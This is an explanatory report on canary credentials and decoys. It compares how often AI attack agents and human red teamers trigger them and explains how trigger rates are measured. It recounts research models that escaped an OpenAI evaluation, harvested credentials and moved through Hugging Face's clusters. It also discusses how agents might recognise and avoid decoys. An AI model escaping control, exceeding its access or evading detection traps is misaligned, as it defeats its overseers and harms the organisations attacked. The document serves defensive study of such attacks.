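# How often AI hacking agents and human intruders trigger canary credentials and decoys

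## What canary credentials and decoys are, and who runs into them

A canary credential is a fake password, key or access token that a defender leaves where an intruder is likely to find it, and that raises an alert when someone tries to log in with it. Other decoys include fake files, accounts, database records and servers whose only purpose is to reveal whoever makes contact with them. Security teams designed these traps for human intruders, but they now also face attacks in which a large language model chooses and carries out the steps. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, describes one such attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An autonomous program harvested cloud credentials and moved through several of the company's internal computer clusters over a weekend. Researchers have only recently begun to study whether such programs run into decoys more often than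 skilled people do, and much of the evidence comes from companies that sell decoys or automated attack testing.

The idea behind decoys is much older than the software. Symantec (2003) traces it to map-makers who were said to add non-existent towns to their maps to spot copies, and to Cliff Stoll, who planted files to track a German hacker and told the story in *The Cuckoo's Egg*. Augusto Paes de Barros coined the word "honeytoken" on a mailing list in 2003. It means a decoy that is data rather than a computer. Symantec's standard example is a hospital database with an invented patient named John F. Kennedy. No doctor treats this patient, so an employee who opens the record is probably snooping.

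### One cloud key, from planting to alert

Keys to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, are a common form of canary credential. A real key is a pair of character strings that a customer's software uses to identify itself to AWS. An intruder who steals a working pair may be able to read the customer's data or run servers at the customer's expense. Thinkst, which sells decoys, gives away a fake version for free and explains how it works in *Canarytokens' new member* (2017).

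To request a key, the defender enters an email address and a reminder of where the key will go. Thinkst's service then creates a new user with no permissions inside an AWS account that Thinkst controls, and generates a key pair for that user. The pair is genuine in that AWS issued it. The defender copies it into a file, for example on a web server or the chief executive's laptop. The security writer Zeltser suggests using an ordinary-looking credentials or configuration file. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet attacks, notes that the result looks just like the file in which a developer would store a real key.

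Opening the file doesn't trigger an alert, because reading text on one machine sends nothing to AWS. But to find out what the key gives access to, the intruder has to send AWS a request signed with it. AWS refuses the request because the key's user has no permissions, and records the attempt in its activity log, CloudTrail. A filter picks out that record, and a small program emails the defender the IP address the request came from, the software that sent it, and the reminder of where the key was placed. In 2017 the email could take up to 20 minutes to arrive.

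*Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens* describes a similar system that Bourke and Grzelak built at the software company Atlassian. Each key has a policy that denies every action on every resource. An intruder who tries a key sees an error message and moves on, while the defender learns which action the intruder attempted.

The reminder is often the most useful line in the email because it identifies the system that leaked the key, whereas the source address may belong to a machine that the intruder has rented or hijacked. Grafana Labs, a software company, had planted canary keys among the secrets attached to its code repositories. An attacker stole the secrets and ran a scanning tool to see which worked. That check triggered the alert, and the key's location showed the company how the attacker had got in. Cox (2026), in *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach*,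 describes the same approach on a larger scale, with a different canary credential in every container and virtual machine. Cox writes for Tracebit, which sells this service.

### Why one contact is enough

Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of decoy systems and language models, that single entries in ordinary security logs seldom hold enough information to tell an attack from routine work. Analysts have to combine evidence from many sources. Hugging Face's staff had this trouble in 2026. In a passage that Cox quotes, they describe correlating "thousands of low-signal events across several systems" while the attacking program kept trying new paths.

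A decoy avoids the problem because nobody's job should require contact with it. If that holds, the defender needs no statistical model of normal behaviour, and a single contact justifies an investigation. Symantec's 2003 article pointed out that a confused employee may still open a fake document while looking for something else. Approved AI coding assistants, which also read files and try keys, are a newer source of innocent contact.

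### Touching a decoy and using one

The older kind of decoy is a whole computer, usually called a honeypot. Bridges and colleagues place honeypots on a scale from cheap simulations to real systems. The simulations imitate a few services and pose little risk to the surrounding network. Real systems let a defender watch an intruder at length, but they cost more and are more dangerous if the intruder breaks out. A honeytoken costs almost nothing by comparison and can be placed among real data. Defenders also scatter breadcrumbs, which are notes or files on genuine systems that point towards a decoy. According to UKAuthority, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre treats breadcrumbs as one of three elements of cyber deception, alongside honeypots and tripwires that detect an intruder's interactions.

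Besides fake servers and fake keys, defenders can set up fake cloud resources. Thinkst's *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (2025) describes decoy database tables, storage folders and stored secrets that are placed in the customer's own cloud account and raise an alert when someone interacts with them.

These decoys raise the alarm at different moments, so it matters which event an experiment counts. A *touch* is any recorded contact with a decoy, including listing or reading it if the defender logs those actions. A *use* is an attempt to log in or act with a canary credential. In one of Symantec's examples, a defender plants an email in a finance chief's mailbox with a login for a financial server that is itself a decoy. An intruder who connects to the server has touched it, and if they then enter the planted login, they have also used a canary credential and shown that they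 were reading the finance chief's mail.

Many people who find a key never use it, and how many do depends heavily on who is looking. Bourke and Grzelak published canary keys on two public websites every half hour for about a week. On a site for sharing code, somebody tried 82% of the keys, always about 30 minutes after publication, which suggests automated collection. On a site for sharing snippets of text, each post drew around 60 views within minutes, but somebody tried only 9% of the keys during the week, 12 to 48 hours after they were posted. The visitors were scavengers on the open internet, not intruders inside a company, so neither percentage applies to break-ins.

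### How an agent works

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out in a loop. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) separates the model from the harness, meaning the tools, instructions and control loop around it. The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command" or "fetch this page". The harness executes the request and returns the output to the model as text, and the model then writes its next call.

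Dawson and Wood (2026), in *StealthBench*, a benchmark of how discreetly attacking agents behave, write a whole attack as an alternating sequence:

τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₙ, oₙ)

Each *a* is a tool call and each *o* is its output. A canary key first appears in the sequence as a short string inside an *o*. It raises an alert only if a later *a* uses that string.

The harness shapes this sequence as much as the model does. Pasquini and colleagues show that harnesses differ in how long they let a command run, whether they run several calls at once, and how they process output before the model reads it. A harness also sets budgets. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a laboratory study by an independent researcher, capped web requests, model turns, tokens (the units of text a model processes) and running time, and some agents ran out of budget before any defence stopped them. A measured response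 to decoys therefore applies to one model in one harness, and the same model may behave differently in another.

Some harnesses run several agents at once. Ghifiardi gave agents separate roles, including reconnaissance, collecting credentials and exploiting weaknesses. When roles are divided this way, one agent can find a key and another can try it. The attack on Hugging Face ran across many short-lived isolated environments, and Fortune (2026) reports that it involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

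### How a skilled person weighs the risk

Human intruders also act, look at the result and act again, but the good ones weigh the risk of being seen. Dawson and Wood define stealth as reaching an objective without revealing one's presence, capabilities or collected intelligence. It includes what they call noise discipline, which means avoiding actions that leave more visible traces without advancing the goal. An intruder working this way would consider that using a password found in a file may open the next system, or may alert the defenders and waste everything gained so far.

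Suspecting that decoys are present can change how attackers behave. Bourke and Grzelak report that attackers who learn of planted credentials get "really nervous", perhaps enough to walk away from real ones, but this is a practitioner's impression without a count behind it. Better evidence comes from Ferguson-Walter (2022), *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, a US government researcher's summary of experiments with red teamers, the professionals organisations hire to attack their own systems. Red teamers who knew about decoys became more cautious, and once they also knew how the decoys worked, they fell back on slower methods. Even so, 90% of organisations prefer not to advertise that they use deception, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*.

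Experiments usually use red teamers as substitutes for criminals and spies because real intruders don't volunteer, but the substitution is imperfect. Participants in Ferguson-Walter's larger experiment had little time and faced no live defenders. She thinks the time limit probably made many of them more aggressive or less careful. A patient spy might touch fewer decoys than they did.

Some capable people also try everything, and did so before language models did. Most of the people who found and tried Bourke and Grzelak's keys attempted one or two actions and gave up, but a few, whom the pair took for seasoned professionals, had written scripts to attempt every action a key could allow.

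### Two hypotheses

Agents are usually expected to search everything within reach and try every credential they find, and so to trip decoys more often than careful people do. Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI-driven or agentic cyberattack?* (2026) argues that computing time is cheap and an agent gains nothing by hesitating, whereas a careful person might pause at a credential that looks too convenient. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) argues that decoys exploit what an attacker wants, and that agents pursue their objectives so doggedly that they are at least as vulnerable as people. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from Horizon3.ai, which sells automated attack testing, adds that an agent can explore many parts of a network in parallel at almost no extra cost. All three companies have a commercial interest in the subject.

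The Hugging Face attack fits this picture in part. The attackers were research models that had escaped from an evaluation at OpenAI, which lists exposed credentials among the means they used. In a timeline of the incident, Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, describes agents finding another organisation's credential in a public archive of leaked text, checking that it worked and posting its location on a message board they shared. Checking a credential this way would trigger an alert if it were a canary. Yet Fortune quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agent made every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which simulates an action without performing it. This suggests the agent was careful to avoid damage, but not necessarily detection. Dawson and Wood found that agents given neutral instructions, with no mention of stealth, often completed their tasks in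 conspicuous ways. However, a panel of language models judged the agents' behaviour, and no human testers attempted the same tasks.

The rival hypothesis is that agents trigger fewer alerts, because an agent can read far more material than a person can and may notice that a planted asset does not fit its surroundings. Tracebit makes this argument too, in a post that calls attacking agents an existential threat to its business. It says in *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) that it has already found more capable models harder to deceive. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) says that an agent can reconsider whether a fake host is worth the effort, while a fixed attack script may keep attacking the host once it has selected it. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attacking agent that identified honeypots far more reliably when its instructions told it what to look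 for.

An agent may also miss the decoys because it doesn't need to look around. In Ghifiardi's first study, a small model found a real key that the target was leaking, exported the protected records in six requests and never requested a decoy. The study had only one session in each of two set-ups with decoys, too few to estimate a rate, but it shows that agents don't always search everything.

The two hypotheses can both be true because they concern different steps. Searching broadly brings an agent into contact with more decoys, and suspicion, if the agent acts on it, limits what the agent does with them afterward. For example, an agent that lists and opens every storage folder in a cloud account will touch a fake folder whether or not it suspects the folder is fake, but a canary key in the same account raises no alert until the agent tries it.

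## How a trigger rate is calculated

To decide between the two hypotheses, researchers have to measure how many decoys an attacker reaches separately from what the attacker does with them. Most published figures combine these measurements. *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* (2023) notes that the field has no standard way to evaluate decoys, and researchers report at least four different figures.

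### Four figures and what they leave out

The *rate per encounter* is the number of times attackers acted on a decoy, divided by the number of times they came across one. In *Hacking the Hackers*, Horizon3.ai reports rates of 37% for people and 78.5% for language models, from a questionnaire built on fake file listings and web traffic. The questionnaire showed every respondent every decoy, so the rate measures whether attackers act on decoys they see, but not whether they would find them. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) adds in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that the models answered a single prompt without tools or memory, so they may choose differently during a long attack. The average rate also depends on the mix of decoys. People acted on 54% of the traps in one type of web server configuration file, but on only 30% of those in web requests.

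The *rate per run* is the share of whole attacks in which at least one decoy raised an alert. It's closer to what a defender wants to know, since one alert can start an investigation. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports a rate of 59 out of 59 for teams of agents attacking a cloud account. But a run with one alert counts the same as a run with forty, so the rate shows little difference between attackers once nearly all of them trigger a decoy. It also rises with the number of decoys planted, which the company running the test usually chooses.

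*Time to first touch* runs from the start of the attack to the first alert. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021), a survey, lists a similar measure, mean time to detect, among established metrics. Time to first touch can differ even when the rate per run is the same. In Tracebit's 59 runs, the models GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra both touched a decoy every time, but the median time to first touch was 1 minute 31 seconds for GPT-5.6 Cyber and 12 minutes 36 seconds for GPT-6 Astra.

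The average time to touch a decoy leaves out attackers who never touch one, because those runs have no time to average. Suppose five of ten attackers touch a decoy after two minutes and the other five never do. The average is two minutes, even though half the attacks went unnoticed. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* warns that its average time to a first objective has the same problem, because it covers only the runs that reached one. Its progress curves include every run. A similar curve for decoys would avoid the problem by showing the share of all runs that have touched one by each minute.

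The fourth figure is the *share of successful attacks preceded by an alert*. In Tracebit's June 2026 benchmark, 95.9% of the agents that gained administrator access had triggered a canary before their first critical action. This figure leaves out every attack that failed, and it counts an alert one second before the damage the same as one an hour before. The denominator is also easy to mistake. *Webinar* (Brucato, 2026), a page announcing a talk on the benchmark, gives the 95.9% once as a share of "those runs", just after mentioning 951 attacks, and once as a share of "compromising runs". Only the second wording matches the benchmark.

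The number of successful attacks may also be small. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) reports that no agent completed an attack without raising a canary alert. But the decoy also contained text designed to trigger the model's safety refusals, and agents completed an attack in only about 15% of the runs that included the decoy. The experiment had 152 runs, some without a decoy, so the finding is probably based on fewer than two dozen successful attacks.

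### From one decoy to a whole attack

The rate per run depends on two probabilities for each decoy. Call the chance that the attacker reaches decoy *i* eᵢ, and the chance that the attacker acts on it once there qᵢ. The decoy then raises an alert with probability eᵢqᵢ and stays silent with probability 1 − eᵢqᵢ. Multiplying the second quantity across all the decoys gives the chance that every one stays silent, and subtracting that from 1 gives the rate per run:

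P(at least one trigger) = 1 − ∏(1 − eᵢqᵢ)

An attacker "acts" on a fake AWS key by trying it, but acts on one of Tracebit's fake stored secrets just by reading it. For those secrets, q is the chance that an attacker who sees a secret's name opens it. A high rate per run in Tracebit's tests is therefore better evidence that agents look widely than that they try every credential they find.

The table below is a hypothetical example. The values 0.37 and 0.785 come from Horizon3.ai's questionnaire, but the number of decoys each attacker reaches is made up.

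| Illustrative attacker | Decoys reached | Chance of acting on each | Runs with at least one trigger | Average triggers per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3 | 0.37 | 75% | 1.1 |
| Agent that searches broadly | 9 | 0.37 | 98% | 3.3 |
| Agent that judges poorly | 3 | 0.785 | 99% | 2.4 |

The person comes across three decoys and has a 0.63 chance of avoiding each, so the chance of triggering at least one is 1 − 0.63³, or 0.75. The broad searcher is equally likely to avoid each decoy but comes across nine, which raises its rate to 1 − 0.63⁹, or 0.98. The poor judge comes across only three but has a 0.215 chance of avoiding each, so its rate is 1 − 0.215³, or 0.99. The two agents have almost the same rate per run, even though they trigger decoys for different reasons.

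The difference matters to a defender who has room for only one decoy. If both agents reach it, the poor judge triggers it 78.5% of the time and the broad searcher 37%. To tell the two agents apart, researchers need a record of every decoy an attacker reached, including the ones the attacker ignored. An agent's transcript provides that record. For human attackers, researchers need something like the keystroke logs and screen recordings that Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues collected from professional red teamers in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021).

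### When decoys aren't independent

The multiplication assumes that what happens at one decoy doesn't change the odds at the next. Real attackers break this assumption in several ways.

Putting the average rate per encounter, q, into the formula tends to give too high a rate per run, because attackers differ from each other. If 37% of attackers act on every decoy they meet and the rest act on none, the rate per encounter is 37%. The rate per run is also 37%, not the 75% the formula gives, and extra decoys don't raise it. Smaller differences between attackers have a smaller effect in the same direction.

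Attackers may also reach many decoys in a single action. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues built a network of 50 real machines and 50 decoys, and anyone who scanned the full range of addresses contacted all the decoys. The chance of at least one touch was therefore roughly the chance that an attacker ran one scan, and five decoys might have given almost the same chance as fifty. Attackers also learn as they go. Someone who recognises a fake file may distrust the next one, and someone who follows a breadcrumb becomes more likely to reach the decoy it points to.

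Replacing eᵢqᵢ with the chance that decoy *i* triggers, given that none of the earlier ones did, makes the formula exact. But estimating those chances requires data from whole attacks, and anyone who has such data can count the runs with an alert. The formula is more useful for explaining a measured rate than for predicting one from a questionnaire.

Real credentials matter as well, because an attacker who finds a working one may stop looking. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, model an attacker who tricks an AI assistant into revealing one of the credentials it can see. If *m* are real, *k* are fake and the attacker picks at random, then

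P(detection) = k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

where β is the chance that the detector misses a fake credential that has leaked. With one real credential, three fakes and a perfect detector, the defender catches 75% of attempts. The answer is the same for an intruder who tries credentials in random order until one works, because the alert depends only on whether the first one tried is fake. An agent that tries everything it finds is certain to be caught. Chauhan and Revankar call their formula a modelling assumption, and warn that it fails if the attacker can tell which credential is real.

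### How much a few dozen runs can show

Even if every run in a small experiment is a hit, the true trigger rate may be below 100%. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. Ghifiardi uses the Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples and for rates near 100%. When all *n* runs are hits, the lower end of the interval is n/(n + 1.96²), which is 94% for Tracebit's 59 hits in 59 runs. In one of Ghifiardi's experiments, an agent used the planted canary key in 19 of 20 sessions, which gives an interval from 76% to 99%.

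These intervals cover only random variation among similar runs, not differences between networks or future models. Tracebit's 59 runs pool six models, with nine or ten runs each. For a single model with ten hits in ten runs, the lower end of the interval falls to 72%. Large totals can also mislead. The 10,962 answers in *Hacking the Hackers* come from 21 models and 174 questions, with three answers per model to each question. A model's answers to the same question are likely to be similar, so they add much less information than answers from new models would.

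Comparing two groups takes more runs than describing one. A standard formula for the number needed in each group is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates and p̄ is their average. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For rates of 95% and 75% the answer is 49 runs per group. Tracebit used about ten per model and set-up in its October 2026 tests. With ten runs in each group, a standard exact test separates a perfect score only from a score of five or lower. To separate the two agents in the table by their rates per run, a researcher would need about 6,000 runs of each.

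### What a fair comparison holds equal

Trigger rates for people and agents are comparable only if both groups had the same opportunities to reach decoys and the same reasons to avoid them. Existing experiments differ widely on both, and adding more runs doesn't correct for those differences.

The task largely determines how many decoys an attacker reaches. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues asked red teamers to learn as much as they could about a company network in a day. Tracebit told agents to explore a cloud account fully and do as much as possible without destroying anything. Ghifiardi's task listed the web addresses to try, including the one that served the canary key, so nearly every session was bound to reach it. The proportion of decoys also varies widely. Half the machines in the red teamers' network were decoys, while Tracebit's July 2026 experiment placed one fake secret among roughly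 300 cloud resources.

Time limits are harder to match, because an agent can do far more in an hour than a person. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested seven models with different amounts of computing. Progress through an attack grew by a roughly constant amount each time the computing was multiplied by a given factor, and the researchers saw no plateau. More computing therefore probably takes an agent past more decoys. Researchers could compare people and agents twice, once after equal time and once after equal progress towards the goal.

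Each attacker also needs a clean copy of the same environment. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues gave every participant an identical network. Tracebit now starts each experiment with a blank environment, after finding that agents were discovering footholds left by earlier agents. The harness can differ too, as it did in July, when Tracebit ran Claude Opus 4.8 in one harness and the other models in another. The 59 runs in which every agent touched a canary took place in an account that held nine other traps, including a fake security report that labelled real resources as honeypots. Those traps may have changed how much the agents explored.

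Instructions about stealth need to match too. Tracebit's July prompt told agents to act stealthily where possible. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues worried that a direct order would change how people naturally behave, so they only hinted at it by telling participants that they represented an advanced persistent threat, a type of group known for stealth.

The definition of a touch can reverse a result. The decoys in the red teamers' network raised separate alerts for any contact, for scans across several decoys, for closer probing of one decoy, and for login attempts. Every participant who faced decoys set off some alert before reporting a successful break-in to a real machine. But only 22 of about 30 people who knew nothing of the deception tried to log in to a decoy, as did 11 of about 30 who had read that deception might be present. By that measure, the warning appears to reduce contact with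 decoys. It appears to increase contact if the researcher counts all alerts, which averaged 19,668 per person in the informed group and 12,090 in the uninformed group.

### Runs that end early and models that refuse

Agents sometimes crash, run out of budget or decline to attack, and which of these runs are counted can change the trigger rate by several percentage points. Ghifiardi included every failure and timeout. The agent used the canary key in 19 of 20 sessions, or 95%. In the other session, it fetched the bait, tried a different credential and ran out of turns. Excluding that session as incomplete would have raised the rate to 100%.

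In October, Tracebit counted runs that stopped early or achieved nothing, but excluded refusals, blocks by the model's provider and technical failures. In July, it excluded runs that failed for reasons it considered unrelated, such as the model filling its context window. That may be related to decoys, because an agent that reads a lot is more likely both to fill its context window and to open a fake secret. Tracebit scored 599 of the 951 runs in the June benchmark.

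How to count a refusal depends on when it happens. If a model refuses at the outset, no attack takes place, and a criminal would probably switch to another model, so it makes sense to exclude the run when measuring how often attacks trigger decoys. A run in which the model stops partway should be counted, along with any alerts it raised, because the model has already had a chance to touch a decoy. Suppose a researcher launches 100 runs, 20 end in immediate refusals, and 60 of the other 80 touch a decoy. The rate is 75% of attacks but 60% of launches, and a careful study would report both. Tracebit couldn't test Anthropic's Fable because the model's safeguards blocked the work, so the published rates describe only models that will carry out an attack.

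Experiments with people also exclude some participants, but this is easier to defend when the reasons don't depend on what the participants did. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues started with 139 red teamers and analysed 123. They removed five because of faulty data collection, ten whose session started late and one who didn't meet the entry criteria.

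## How often human intruders touch decoys

The best figures for skilled people come from the Tularosa study, an experiment on red teamers by Ferguson-Walter and colleagues. All 60 participants who faced decoys set off at least one alert, as did the agents in all 59 of Tracebit's runs. But half the machines on the red teamers' network were decoys, and a single scan could touch all of them. Only 33 of the 60 (55%) went on to attempt a login on a decoy. The participants don't seem to have been very cautious, although the experiment gave them little reason to be.

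### How the Tularosa study worked

*The Tularosa Study* describes the design of an experiment in which more than 130 professional red teamers spent two days attacking simulated company networks. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoys and whether participants read the warning "There may be deception on the network." Of the people in the first-day analysis, 35 had neither decoys nor a warning, 28 had only the warning, 30 had only decoys, and 30 had both.

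Participants had worked in security for about eight years on average, including about four years of breaking into networks. Each received a laptop loaded with more than 600 security tools and a second laptop for searching the internet and reporting discoveries to imaginary teammates. The researchers didn't tell participants to steal any particular file, because they wanted to see what participants would consider valuable.

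Every network had 25 real Windows and 25 real Linux machines. The groups with decoys also faced 25 Windows decoys and 25 Linux decoys. A decoy answered a scan almost exactly as a real machine would, and some appeared to have extra weaknesses, but every attempt to break into one failed. A failed attack didn't by itself reveal a decoy, because attacks on real machines also fail for many reasons.

On the second day, participants attacked a similar network under a different condition. Ferguson-Walter wrote in 2022 that the team was still analysing that day's data, so the results below come from the first day.

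### Contact was universal, but deliberate attacks were fewer

All 60 participants set off an alert, so the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the rate per run is 94%. Participants without the warning set off their first alert after an average of 20.6 minutes, and those with it after 11.7 minutes. These averages include every participant.

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found that all 60 set off an alert before reporting any break-in to a real machine. This finding is slightly weaker than it sounds, because people may report a break-in some time after it happens, and 13% of participants in the whole study sent no live reports.

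The decoys raised four kinds of alert. The table gives the averages for the group that wasn't warned, whose situation was probably closer to an ordinary break-in because most organisations don't advertise their decoys.

| Alert | What sets it off | Average per person |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | Any data packet sent to a decoy | 12,677 |
| Scan | Contact with several decoys within a short time | 412 |
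| Probe | Several packets sent to one decoy within a short time | 892 |
| Login attempt | An interactive login, by hand or through an attack tool | 461 |

The figures don't add up to the overall average of 12,090, probably because the researchers removed extreme values separately for each kind. Most of the alerts came from scanning software, which sends many packets to each address. People deliberately chose targets far less often. When participants in this group used Metasploit, a common attack tool, against one specific machine at a time, they targeted an average of 1.7 decoys each.

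Those choices show little sign that people avoided the decoys. Across the two groups that faced decoys, 52% of the commands containing a network address named a decoy. Half the network was decoys, so choosing at random would have produced about the same share. Decoys received only 35% of the data packets, perhaps because a real machine exchanges more data once someone gets in.

Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys. In her dissertation, *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense*, Ferguson-Walter (2020) counted the machines that participants misidentified. In the groups with decoys, more than 95% of these errors were decoys mistaken for real machines. However, she counted an attempt to break into a decoy as evidence of that error, and some participants may have attacked machines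 they already suspected were decoys.

Of the actions measured in these results, attempting to log in to a decoy is the most similar to using a canary credential. Of the 30 people who did not receive the warning, 22 (73%, confidence interval 56% to 86%) attempted at least one login on a decoy. Some of these alerts came from attack tools that attempt logins automatically, so the person may not have thought of the action as logging in.

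The 73% also depends on there being 50 decoys to choose from. A single decoy picked at random would have caught an average of 1.5% of the 22 people if everyone who touched a decoy had tried only one, and 73% if they had each tried all 50. The published totals aren't detailed enough to work out where in that range the real figure falls, so a defender can't use them to estimate what one decoy server would catch.

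### Attackers who met decoys did less damage

Some participants faced no decoys, so the researchers could measure how decoys affected attacks on real machines. Participants aimed commands at an average of 32 real machines when there were no decoys and 23 when there were. They reported an average of 6.5 successful break-ins without decoys and 1.4 with them. The 1.4 should probably be nearer 2, because the paper's separate averages for the two groups with decoys are 2.3 and 1.9, but the drop is large either way. Valuable files left the network in 13 of 63 attacks without decoys and 6 of 60 with them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

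Some of this effect may come from the network's larger size. Adding 50 decoys doubled the number of machines, and the study had no comparison group with 50 extra real ones. Ferguson-Walter says the team chose this design because defenders add decoys to a network rather than replace real machines with them.

Failed attacks also kept people in contact with the decoys. EternalBlue, a well-known method of breaking into Windows machines, worked on several real machines but never on a decoy. Screen recordings showed 3,015 EternalBlue failure messages in the group that had decoys but wasn't warned about them, nearly three times as many as in any other group. People who don't know about decoys may keep retrying an attack that can't work, and each attempt gives the defender another chance to detect them.

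### Smaller experiments point the same way

Before the Tularosa study, a team of three red teamers attacked a working research network in four exercises about six months apart. In the first, they didn't know that 19% of the machines were decoys. Ferguson-Walter reports that they launched 83% of their attacks against those decoys. On average, a decoy drew about 20 times as many attacks as a real computer. The team targeted the machines that looked most vulnerable, which were running Windows XP. The decoys attracted attackers much more strongly than in the Tularosa study, but this result comes from one team, and the decoys' appearance probably explains much of it.

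She also describes the Moonraker study, in which software intercepted some of the attackers' commands and returned false results. Participants, who didn't know about the deception, spent 3.5 times as long trying to connect to decoys as they spent on real machines.

*Decoys in Cybersecurity* (Aggarwal, Du and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people lost points for attacking decoys. They used HackIT, a simulator in which players type simplified attack commands. The 48 participants had passed a short security quiz but weren't professional red teamers. Each had an hour to steal files from a network of 40 machines, 20 of them honeypots. Stealing a file earned 100 points on a real machine and lost 100 on a honeypot. Breaking in and leaving without the file earned 30 points on a real machine and lost 30 on a honeypot.

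One group faced honeypots with default settings, a second faced honeypots disguised as real machines, and a third faced both disguised honeypots and real machines made to look like honeypots. The second and third groups aimed a significantly larger share of their attacks at honeypots than the first did, although the paper plots these shares without giving the numbers. The number of successful break-ins to honeypots didn't differ significantly, possibly because the disguised honeypots let only 40% of attacks succeed, while the default ones let all of them succeed. The disguise would still have helped a defender who receives an alert for every attempt.

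Participants tried to avoid the penalty, often by running a command that estimated whether a machine was fake, even though it was only 50% reliable and took about ten seconds of their hour. But every participant faced the penalty, so the experiment can't show how many attacks the penalty prevented. Losing points in a game is also much milder than losing access to a network after weeks of work.

*Modeling the effects of different honeypot proportions in a deception-based security game* reports that, in another game, a higher proportion of honeypots led people to attack honeypots more often but also to decline to attack more often. A network that is half decoys may therefore produce more contact with decoys than a typical company network, and may deter some cautious people from attacking at all.

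### Evidence on planted credentials is much thinner

The Tularosa study used decoy machines, so its results don't show how often people use a canary credential. The network did contain something similar, a real administrator account that the researchers had used to set up the machines. Of the participants who had no decoys and no warning, 53% tried to use the account, compared with 25% of those who had both decoys and a warning.

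The 53% includes people who never got far enough to find the account. According to Ferguson-Walter and colleagues, those who broke into at least one real machine typically tried it. If the account had been a canary, it would probably have caught many of the most successful attackers in that group. But it was genuine and offered a plausible way to reach other machines, so a planted credential that leads nowhere or looks out of place might attract fewer people.

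*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes three later experiments, each with 19 or 20 skilled attackers who worked for two eight-hour days on a network of about 40 virtual machines. In the first and third experiments, the researchers planted files, credentials and other items designed to provoke particular errors of judgement. One was a notes file pointing to credentials that offered faster access at a higher risk of detection, though a slower, safer route was also available. The second experiment left these items out for comparison.

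The team has released its recordings of keystrokes, commands and network traffic, and for the third experiment it labelled when participants encountered planted items. Other researchers could use those labels to calculate how often people who find a planted credential go on to use it, a rate missing from the Tularosa results. *Honeyquest* (2024) asked 47 people to mark traps and targets in a questionnaire, which measures judgement but not behaviour during a break-in.

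A study by Shabtai and colleagues, described in *WiP* (2024), tested decoys on dishonest insiders. Students played bankers who approved loans and could earn a larger commission by improperly sending a customer to a private lender. When 20% of the applications on their list were fake, the fakes were enough to detect all the improper referrals, presumably because students who cheated also picked fakes. The researchers had designed the fakes to promise large commissions, and the students had legitimate access to the list, so the result is weak evidence of how an outsider would treat a password they found.

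A rate is harder to calculate for real break-ins. Ferguson-Walter describes a honeypot that researchers left open to the internet for 419 days. It received more than 500,000 connections over SSH, a common way of logging in to a remote machine. The researchers used signs such as typing mistakes to tell people from automated programs, and found that the people were mostly unskilled. Many more intruders may have seen the machine and ignored it, but nobody can count them.

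The same problem affects canary credentials inside companies. A company learns about an intruder who tries a canary key, as Grafana Labs did, but usually not about one who reads the key and leaves it alone. Bourke and Grzelak avoided part of this problem in their tests because they knew how many keys they had published, but their visitors were scavenging for keys on public websites. To measure a rate for real intruders, investigators would have to reconstruct many whole break-ins, including those that set off no decoy, and work out which planted credentials each intruder had seen.

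### Red teamers may be noisier than spies

The Tularosa participants had little to lose by being noticed, because the network had no live defenders. The instructions did ask them not to compromise "future network operations", and many wrote that they wanted to stay hidden. But Ferguson-Walter notes that professional penetration tests don't always require stealth, since the network's owner has authorised the attack.

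The schedule also encouraged participants to rush. Only 12% said their usual engagements last one or two days, while more than half said a week or longer. A spy with months could wait for passwords to appear in ordinary use, or study a machine before contacting it.

Other differences could raise or lower the rate. More than 70% of participants usually work in teams, but in this study they worked alone and used standard tools instead of their own. A colleague might have lowered the rate by spotting a decoy that one person missed, or raised it by scanning more of the network. All the participants came through US companies. Their experience in breaking into networks ranged from three months to 20 years, and they rated their own expertise in it at an average of 2.9 out of 5, so the results describe working professionals rather than an elite group.

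Participants also knew that researchers were watching. A contractor who took part in what appears to be the same experiment wrote in CISO MAG, a security trade magazine, that they learned it was an experiment on human subjects only when signing the final contract. Each participant worked in a private stall and wore a device that measured heart rate and other signs of stress.

Criminals are unlikely to volunteer for a monitored test, since it would expose the techniques they depend on. They may also differ from red teamers in temperament. On personality tests, the red teamers were more agreeable and conscientious, and less spontaneous, than the general population. If criminals are more impulsive, they might touch more decoys than the red teamers did, even if spies would touch fewer. Ferguson-Walter says that researchers don't yet understand these differences well, and that a controlled experiment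 on criminals may never be possible.

### How low could the human rate go?

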